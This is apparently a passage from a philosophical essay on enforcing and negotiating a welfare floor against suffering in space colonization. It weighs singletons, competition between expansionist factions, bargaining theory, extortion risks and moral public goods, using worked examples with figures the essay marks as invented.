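In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that technology and growing freedom would make our descendants just as varied if they stayed on Earth. If variety leads to war and suffering, that would also justify suppressing it here, by force if necessary. Ćirković therefore calls Torres's case at its core "an argument against diversity as such". He adds that history's worst crimes, such as genocides, inquisitions and purges, came from attempts to impose uniformity.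 He considers suppressing personal freedoms, including the freedom to diversify, comparable to personal extinction or worse.

This is a good reply to Torres, but a welfare floor is a much narrower proposal. It forbids one condition in every kind of mind and doesn't have to control anyone's body, language, religion or politics. Ćirković accepts at least one universal prohibition. He writes that building the pyramids would have been immoral if slaves had done it, because slavery is immoral. A ban on slavery doesn't dictate how free people live. A right to change oneself also doesn't obviously include a right to create someone else who suffers.

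The answer works less well against the complaint about authority, because enforcing a narrow ban can require broad powers. Enforcing a law against one kind of computation, for example, requires the power to inspect any computer that might be running it.

### What it takes to enforce a narrow ban

Accelerationists have general reasons to expect such an authority to fail. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that planners never have complete information, that they rely on models simple enough for people to understand, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy damages everything below it. The notes also appeal to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, so suppressing variety should slow adaptation.

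These arguments are stronger against a planned economy than against a floor, because inspectors wouldn't have to predict or plan anything. The extent to which Fisher's theorem applies depends on who suffers. As an invented example, suppose half of a population grows by 4% a year and the other half by 6%. If suffering is equally common in both halves, removing it need not change the variance in growth rates. If only the faster half suffers, and the floor slows its growth to 4%, the variance disappears and adaptation stops.

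The danger of concentrated power is harder to dismiss. Bostrom warns in *What is a Singleton?* that if a singleton (one power in control of everything) goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad, whereas rivals may overtake a single badly run state. If, hypothetically, enforcing the floor brought a 2% chance of a permanent tyranny no better than no expansion, the expected loss would be about 2% of the achievable value. That could exceed the value lost by using resources on inspectors.

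How much of this risk comes from the floor depends on what else a civilization has to police. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted that sadists, and technologies that could destroy everything, raise similar questions about control. If a government already inspects computers and laboratories for these threats, checking for suffering as well adds little to its power. Without such inspections, the floor would account for the whole increase.

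Distance makes central enforcement nearly impossible. The star Gliese 581 is about 20 light-years from Earth, so news of a violation there would take 20 years to reach Earth. Inspectors travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 82 years to get there, so a victim would wait more than a century for help.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could instead give every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including a law requiring all their descendants to share that desire. Safety standards would improve with technology, so the probability of defection would approach zero.

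Approaching zero is not quite enough, because the probability also has to fall fast enough. Let pₙ be the chance that the nth generation in a line of colonies drops the desire. The chance that the line is still loyal after n generations is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the risk of defection in generation n is pₙ = 1/(n + 1), the risk shrinks towards zero, but almost every line still defects eventually, because the chance that a line has not defected after n generations is also 1/(n + 1). But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the chance that a line ever defects is less than 2%.

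Such a system would need few inspectors, but people who value free creation might prefer inspectors to this system. A universe in which everyone is born wanting to obey one law is close to what Hanson means by mind control. A less intrusive method would build the restriction into the computers that run minds, so that they could not run any state below the floor. The minds could then want anything, including an end to the rule. But whoever controlled the computers' software would still have enormous power.

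### Losing ground to the unrestrained

A group could avoid the problem of authority by adopting a floor for itself and leaving everyone else alone. But it would then face what the researcher Jim Buhler calls the "upside-focused colonist curse". Buhler expects those who care little about suffering to end up controlling the most space, because concern for suffering slows expansion.

Buhler measures this handicap by the "disvalue penalty", the amount of harm, by a group's own standards, that it would have to cause to achieve as much value as possible. He compares people with humane values, who like pleasure and dislike suffering, with "positive utilitarians", who like pleasure and don't mind suffering. If, for example, all-out expansion causes 3 units of suffering for every 10 units of value, the humane group's penalty is 3/10, so suffering would cancel 30% of what it gains. The humane group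 therefore has a reason to expand carefully, while the positive utilitarians, whose penalty is zero, can start at once.

An obvious response is to expand first and be careful later, which Carlsmith discusses as the "strategy-stealing assumption". Under this assumption, a group with good values can copy its most ruthless rival and behave differently only when it uses the resources. Buhler replies that preventing some suffering can't be postponed, because that suffering occurs during the expansion, in the workers that carry it out or in wars. A floor that applies from the start also limits how closely the group can copy its rival while expanding.

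To see how much a handicap matters, suppose that two groups start with equal holdings, R₀. The unrestrained group grows at rate g, and restraint removes a fraction ε of the other group's growth rate. After time t, the unrestrained group has R₀e^(gt) and the restrained group has R₀e^(g(1−ε)t). Dividing the second by the first gives

restrained holdings / unrestrained holdings = e^(−εgt)

For example, suppose g is 5% a year and ε is 2% (both figures are invented). After 1,000 years, εgt = 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1, and the ratio is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. The restrained group's share of the total has fallen from 50% to 27%.

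In those 1,000 years the unrestrained group's holdings grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, enough to go from one star to half of all reachable stars, so growth like this can't continue much longer. In practice the speed of light would end exponential growth far sooner because, as Bostrom points out, it limits resources to polynomial growth. If the unrestrained group's holdings grow by a factor of N before exponential growth stops, then gt = ln N and the ratio is N^(−ε). The ratio therefore depends on total growth, not on its speed. The table uses the example's total growth, gt = 50, with different handicaps.

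| Growth rate lost to restraint (ε) | Restrained holdings compared with the rival's | Share of the total | Loss compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 49% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 37% | 27% | 46% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| 20% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 99.99% |

For someone with linear values, the last column shows how much value they would lose by being the only one to keep the welfare floor. A tiny handicap would do little harm, but a moderate one would be ruinous.

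Competition at the frontier could be harsher still. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, models a wave of colonization in which technology has almost stopped improving and is almost equally available to everyone, so nobody can make up for a handicap with better machines. If two probes head for the same unclaimed galaxy, the one that arrives slightly later may get nothing, so a welfare floor that slowed travel would be an especially serious handicap.

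They might at least keep what they already hold. Ćirković argues that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage over attackers who had crossed interstellar space, and that billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. Carlsmith uses the term "locusts" for settlers who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence, and nobody has experience of interstellar war.

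A floor that binds all settlers removes the handicap, because both groups then grow at g(1 − ε) and the ratio between them stays at 1. In the example, they lose only about 20 years. The main loss comes from enforcement. If inspection used 3% of all resources (another invented figure), a linear expansionist would lose about 3% instead of 46%.

The handicap also affects how strict enforcement has to be. Suppose a group with one millionth of all resources secretly ignores the floor for the same 1,000 years. If ε is 2%, its holdings grow less than three times as much as everyone else's, so it is still tiny when inspectors find it. If ε is 20%, its holdings grow 22,000 times as much, and it ends up with about 2% of all resources. Cheaper painless workers would therefore allow less strict enforcement.

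Carlsmith is optimistic about races that every participant would rather slow down, because they can all gain from a binding deal. But locusts have no reason to sign one, so others would have to stop them from arising or from growing powerful. People who care most about freedom therefore have to choose between a voluntary welfare floor, with which they might lose most of the universe, and one imposed by force.

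### What unguided competition might select

People who hold these views could also reject every welfare floor and let competition determine the outcome. Bostrom gives them a reason to hesitate by describing two ways unguided evolution could eliminate what we value while intelligence and complexity keep increasing. He argues only that we have no good grounds for ruling these out, not that either will happen.

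In one scenario, uploads begin to replace their own mental abilities with specialized modules they hire, for arithmetic, for language and eventually for decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals gradually displace the uploads that keep these abilities. The result may be a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only drab, repetitive work, because humour, love, art and play no longer help anyone to compete.

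We enjoy things like jokes and dancing partly because they helped our ancestors. They can signal fitness in a way that is hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom thinks such signals may stop being useful, since uploads don't need to attract mates and an auditing firm could inspect their abilities directly. Costly display might also survive in forms that benefit nobody else, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed vast amounts of wealth at ceremonies.

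Other writers are more hopeful. Beren Millidge argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that human values arose from harsh competition for scarce resources, so further competition need not erase them. The accelerationists say in their notes that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. Carlsmith concedes that even locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships, and that any mind able to reflect on itself may be conscious. These arguments are uncertain, and they answer Bostrom's first scenario better than his second, because a conscious mind can still have a wretched life.

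Bostrom's scenarios are also bleak by the standards of free creation. Each upload is free to keep its hobbies, but those that do dwindle in number, and nobody chose the way of life that survives. Someone who values open-ended change could therefore want to limit competition to protect freedom. Bostrom rejects the crudest limit, preventing dangerous new kinds of mind from arising, because it might require a static society with no experiments. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that live for more than work. Only a singleton could sustain these policies, since a local power that tried would lose to its rivals, but he thinks the singleton could be minimal and leave room for novelty.

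Hanson would probably still object. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that worries about AI are really about faster change, which sharpens conflicts between generations. He would see a permanent floor as one generation restricting all later ones. In an interview with Daniel Faggella, he also warned that our civilization is losing its ability to adapt and will probably give way to a more adaptive one. But survival doesn't make a successor better. As Bostrom says, if a plague killed every mammal, that would show only that the plague was fitter.

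The risk of extortion gives even people who want to create freely a reason to support a welfare floor. Forethought imagines Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over his resources. People who would never make such threats could lose most of what they own to people who would. An enforced floor would prevent this kind of threat, so anyone who minds suffering even a little could create what they like with less risk of extortion.

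However, the limits that would prevent Bostrom's scenarios differ from a welfare floor. A universe of unconscious modules satisfies every floor because it contains no minds, and endless drudgery satisfies the zero floor as long as it feels no worse than neutral. Only a raised floor would rule out the drudgery. But enforcing either kind of limit would require mostly the same institutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone loses 5% of the achievable value under a minimal singleton and another 0.5% if it also enforces a zero floor. Someone who already wants the singleton as protection against competition loses only the 0.5% by adding the floor. An accelerationist who trusts competition and would otherwise have no singleton loses the full 5.5%.

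## What the costs mean for a bargain with suffering-focused views

An expansionist with rivals should compare accepting a welfare floor with having no deal, which might mean losing everything.

Suppose that a contest will decide who controls all reachable resources, and that an expansionist has probability p of winning. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, the same as no expansion. The suffering-focused side offers support that raises the chance of winning by Δ, in return for a promise to keep the floor. If the floor's value cost is c, winning is then worth only 1 − c, so the expansionist should accept if

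(p + Δ)(1 − c) ≥ p, which means Δ ≥ pc / (1 − c)

If an expansionist has an even chance of winning, a value cost of 1% requires support that raises that chance by half a percentage point, and a value cost of 20% requires 12.5 points. At a value cost of 50%, the other side would have to guarantee victory, and above that no amount of support is enough. Support can make up for a value cost of at most 1 − p, the expansionist's chance of losing without it, so expansionists who are unlikely to win can accept floors with much higher value costs than those who are likely to win.

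### Ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik describes a possible bargain between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all their suffering, and animal welfarists, who would eliminate most of them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning control of the future. If victory is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, each side's expected value is 50. Instead, they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals and compensate the ecologists with some of the substitutes for wild ecosystems described earlier. If the ecologists value this outcome at 60, both sides get 60 for certain.

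Tomasik illustrates the possible deals with the curve E = 100 − A²/100, where A is the welfarists' score and E is the ecologists'. The ecologists lose little from their first concessions. Raising A from 0 to 10 lowers E by 1, while raising it from 90 to 100 lowers E by 19.

Now suppose that the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. They will refuse any deal worth less than 80 to them, and the welfarists will refuse any worth less than 20. That leaves many deals that both prefer to a contest. *The Bargaining Problem*, a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, offers a rule for choosing among them, which is to maximize the product of the two sides' gains:

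(A − 20)(E − 80) = (A − 20)(20 − A²/100)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3A² − 40A − 2,000 = 0, so A ≈ 33.3 and E ≈ 88.9.

| Welfarists' score (A) | Ecologists' score (E) | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 33.3 | 88.9 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 118.5 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

The ecologists give up 11% of what certain victory would bring them, well under the 20% they could accept. In the even contest, Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63, slightly more than Tomasik's 60 each. Theorists have proposed other rules too, and real negotiators might settle anywhere between the first and last rows.

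For an expansionist who values only wild evolution, the curve is close to the straight line E = 100 − A, and no deal on that line is better for both sides than the contest. For supporters of hedonium, the curve is nearly a corner, because a painless universe could give the suffering-focused side 100 and the expansionist 99. Forethought expects little trade between views that are linear in resources, because the best use of a galaxy on one view is usually a poor use on another. Hedonium and strict negative utilitarianism are an exception, since the same galaxy can satisfy both.

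### How much a promise changes

A promise from total utilitarians can add very little for the suffering-focused side, even though supporters of hedonium look like ideal partners on this evidence. If total utilitarians win, they would mostly avoid suffering anyway, so the suffering-focused side gets nearly everything it wants without a promise. Tomasik's example is different because it assumes that the welfarists get 0 if the ecologists win.

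Ord calls this the problem of counterfactual trust. Victoria, the vegetarian in his example, has to trust that Paul will keep his promise to stop eating meat, and also that he wouldn't have stopped without the deal. Contracts and inspections can help her check whether Paul keeps his promise, but not what he would have done otherwise. Paul may not know that himself, and the uncertainty grows with the length of the deal. Ord thinks such deals work best between friends and for about a year, whereas a welfare floor would have to last for billions of years.

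The table below compares four expansionists, each with an even chance of defeating a rival. All the figures are invented. A universe of wild planets contains 1,000 units of suffering, and keeping the zero floor prevents all of it.

| Who promises to keep the floor | Suffering the promise prevents if they win | Value cost | Least support they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 1 | 1% | 0.5 points |
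| Expansionist who doesn't care about suffering | 200 | 1% | 0.5 points |
| Nature lover with mixed values | 500 | 23% | 15 points |
| Lover of wild evolution alone | 1,000 | 100% | no amount is enough |

The nature lover asks for about 30 times as much support as the total utilitarian, but the nature lover's promise prevents 500 times as much suffering. If the suffering-focused side can offer that much support, it does better to bargain for the nature lover's promise.

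The best promise for suffering-focused views to bargain for is one from an expansionist who doesn't care about suffering, such as someone who wants as much growth as possible and would use painful workers only because they are slightly more efficient. The promise would cost this person little and change what they do, as is also true of Paul's promise to Victoria. A low cost is therefore a bad sign only when it is low because the expansionist already wants to avoid suffering.

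The suffering-focused side might do better by supporting total utilitarians without asking for a promise. Suppose the total utilitarian and the nature lover in the table are rivals, each with a 50% chance of winning. The expected suffering is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 500 = 250.5 units. The utilitarian's promise would reduce this by half a unit, while moving one percentage point of probability from the nature lover to the utilitarian would reduce it by about five. The utilitarians can work this out too, so they may expect the support whether or not they promise anything.

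### What a cheap promise still buys

The figure of one unit assumes that the utilitarians stay in control, keep their values and make no serious mistakes. Tomasik doubts that learning digital agents could preserve their goals for billions of years, and expects values to diverge between galaxies that don't communicate. If there is a 10% chance that people indifferent to suffering eventually replace the utilitarians, the expected suffering is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 200 = 20.9 units. A promise that also binds the successors would then prevent about 21 times as much suffering as the table shows.

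To do this, the promise has to outlast the values of the people who made it. A statement of intent would lapse when the successors took over and would prevent only 0.9 units. A law might last longer, especially if other factions could enforce it. Total utilitarians might agree to such a law without getting anything in return, because they already gain from a floor that binds other people.

A promise can also protect against honest mistakes. Total utilitarians might wrongly believe that a new kind of worker feels nothing, and they would have little reason to keep checking. Letting suffering-focused inspectors examine new designs as part of the deal would give the people most worried about such a mistake a chance to find it.

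A permanent floor is also risky because, if it were based on a mistaken theory of suffering, it could forbid harmless minds forever while allowing miserable ones. Forethought lists early lock-in, where early decisions prevent later generations from doing better, among the things that could rule out the best futures. Making the floor easy to amend could reduce this risk, but would also make it easy for indifferent successors to abolish.

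### Exaggerated costs and threats

Outsiders can't easily check how much an expansionist would lose, so the expansionist has a reason to exaggerate. In the 80–20 contest, suppose the ecologists convince the welfarists that the curve is E = 100 − A^1.5/10, which makes small concessions look more harmful to the ecologists than they are. Nash's rule then gives the welfarists about 27 instead of 33, and the ecologists actually get 92.5 instead of 88.9. If the ecologists claimed the curve was a straight line, no deal would seem to benefit both sides and the talks would fail.

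Choosing a different bargaining rule doesn't solve this. *Lying in negotiations* argues that every rule based only on the two sides' utilities and what they get without a deal is as vulnerable to lying as it could be. Someone who knows the other side's values can pretend to have whichever values would get them the deal they like most. Past behaviour gives some protection, since people who have spent fortunes on robot animals can hardly claim that robot animals are worthless to them. But total utilitarians might still be tempted to pretend not to care about suffering, so that they could demand concessions for preventing 200 units of it instead of one.

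A more dangerous tactic is to start causing suffering and then ask for payment to stop. jefftk (2014) points out in *Counterfactual Trust* that people buying milk never wonder whether the shop would have given it to them for free. But if a neighbour offers, for a fee, not to build an extra storey that would block your view of the sea, you would wonder whether they really want the storey or thought of it only to get the money. jefftk suggests that in a large market for promises to be vegetarian, people might eat meat just so they could sell a promise to stop.

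Something similar has happened with pollution. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some Russian plants could earn carbon credits by destroying waste gases. Once producing more waste gas could earn them more credits, they produced more than ever.

Ord accepts that such incentives could remove much of the benefit of moral trade, but doubts they would make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they thought did more harm than good. This is plausible for a single buyer who thinks ahead, but less reassuring when there are many buyers, since each may gain from a trade today while the trades together encourage more extortion.

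Forethought distinguishes threats from ordinary trade because a threat will probably make the world worse in the target's view, whether or not anyone gives in to it. People with suffering-focused views are especially exposed because an extortionist may need few resources to create what they fear most. Forethought thinks that using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value on views that give bad things much more weight than good ones. It is also unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last.

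The suffering-focused side could pay only for changes to what expansionists would have done if nobody had minded suffering. It would then pay nature lovers who wanted to seed planets long before anyone offered them money, but not people who became interested in predators only after hearing about the payments. Many cases would be harder to judge.

### Sacred values and increasing returns

Some people would find an offer of payment insulting. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises, but some also held that no benefit to their people could justify one. In one experiment, one group of settlers considered giving up 99% of the West Bank for peace. A second group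 considered the same deal with an extra billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. A third considered the original deal, but with the Palestinians also giving up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to Palestinians.

Extra material benefits made people without a sacred value less hostile to the deals, but made people with one angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Symbolic concessions by the other side made people with a sacred value less angry and less supportive of violent opposition. Among settlers who held the land sacred, these concessions cut the odds of intense support for violence to about a quarter.

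People who consider wilderness or unmodified human nature sacred might react the same way to an offer of extra galaxies. They might respond better if the suffering-focused side publicly gave up something it held sacred, or acknowledged that a wild planet has value in itself. The experiments measured reactions to imaginary deals in one bitter conflict, so they are only weak evidence about negotiations over space. The experiments also suggest a difficulty on the suffering-focused side, where some people may consider preventing agony sacred and refuse to discuss exemptions from the floor, whatever they are offered.

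Tomasik describes another kind of reluctant bargainer, someone whose returns to resources increase. Suppose the value of a happy brain is proportional to the square of its size, and M is all the matter within reach. A 50% chance of using it all for one brain is worth M²/2, while half the matter for certain is worth only (M/2)² = M²/4. This person would want about 71% of the matter for certain before giving up the gamble, since 0.71² ≈ 0.5. If both sides valued resources this way, no division could satisfy them both. Tomasik thinks such views are rare.

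A welfare floor can suit these people better than dividing territory. If the brain is happy and the floor removes 1% of its value, they would gladly accept the floor in return for guaranteed control of all the matter. A strict negative utilitarian could agree, because they don't need to fill galaxies with anything. The offer would fail only if other factions wanted territory.

### Keeping a deal across galaxies

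Ord suggests that partners who can't fully trust each other could make regular checks and end the deal if anyone cheats. By Tomasik's figures, this would work poorly across the Virgo Supercluster, which he takes to be 110 million light-years wide. If representatives met at the centre, messages from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and decisions would take as long to return. If space did not expand, a trillion years would allow about 10,000 such rounds. If a galaxy's inhabitants broke their promise, they could also destroy the inspectors and deny having done it.

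Tomasik thinks the best time to agree is before the first probes leave. The factions could divide the universe among themselves, or they could send the same compromise everywhere. The second arrangement would remove any advantage from grabbing extra territory, and it seems much safer for a welfare floor. If every settlement included people who cared about suffering and had enough power to act, they could enforce the floor locally, though they would still have to avoid a local war that eliminated them.

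Agreeing early could mean accepting too little. In Tomasik's model, a side's share depends on its chance of winning, including any strength it is likely to gain later. He compares this to founders deciding when to sell a company. Because he expects the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering to grow, he wouldn't settle early for small concessions. But waiting can also go wrong, as when Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google and by 2012 the stock market valued the company at less than that.

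### When several factions want the same floor

People without suffering-focused views may also want a floor. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Each person may care too little to pay for it alone, even though all of them would be better off if everyone paid.

A floor fits this description if most factions mildly dislike suffering wherever it happens. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 equal factions. A faction loses 1 unit of value by keeping the floor in its own territory, and every faction gains 0.01 units from each territory that keeps it. If only one faction keeps the floor, it loses a net 0.99 units. If all of them keep it, each gains 1,000 × 0.01 − 1 = 9 units. But a faction that refuses while the other 999 keep it gains 9.99 units.

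This temptation to free-ride is hard to remove with voluntary contracts. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one faction refuses. If only 90% must sign, each faction may hope that enough others will sign without it. Forethought models 1,000 people who value money spent on a shared good 1% as much as money spent on themselves. They are offered a contract that takes effect if 90% sign. In the model's equilibrium, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time, although it would give each signer about nine times what they paid.

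Factions could also free-ride by changing their own values. A faction that expects to be asked to contribute to a public good can modify itself to stop caring about that good, so that nobody asks. With a welfare floor, this would be worse than lying, because a total utilitarian who really stopped minding suffering might go on to cause it.

Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax people for shared goods. The equivalent for a welfare floor is a law that binds every faction, with a shared budget to pay inspectors and compensate those who lose most. Suffering-focused people would then provide only part of the money. But the law would need the kind of authority that people who value free creation distrust, and a group that can act together is also a more attractive target for threats.

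Coordination helps only if people respond to the better terms. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does, and a joint agreement would not lead people like that to contribute more to a floor. The same institutions could serve other coalitions. In Forethought's example, a group agrees to leave large parts of space as nature preserves, which the essay counts as having no value. If those preserves contained wild animals, the suffering-focused side would consider them a disaster.
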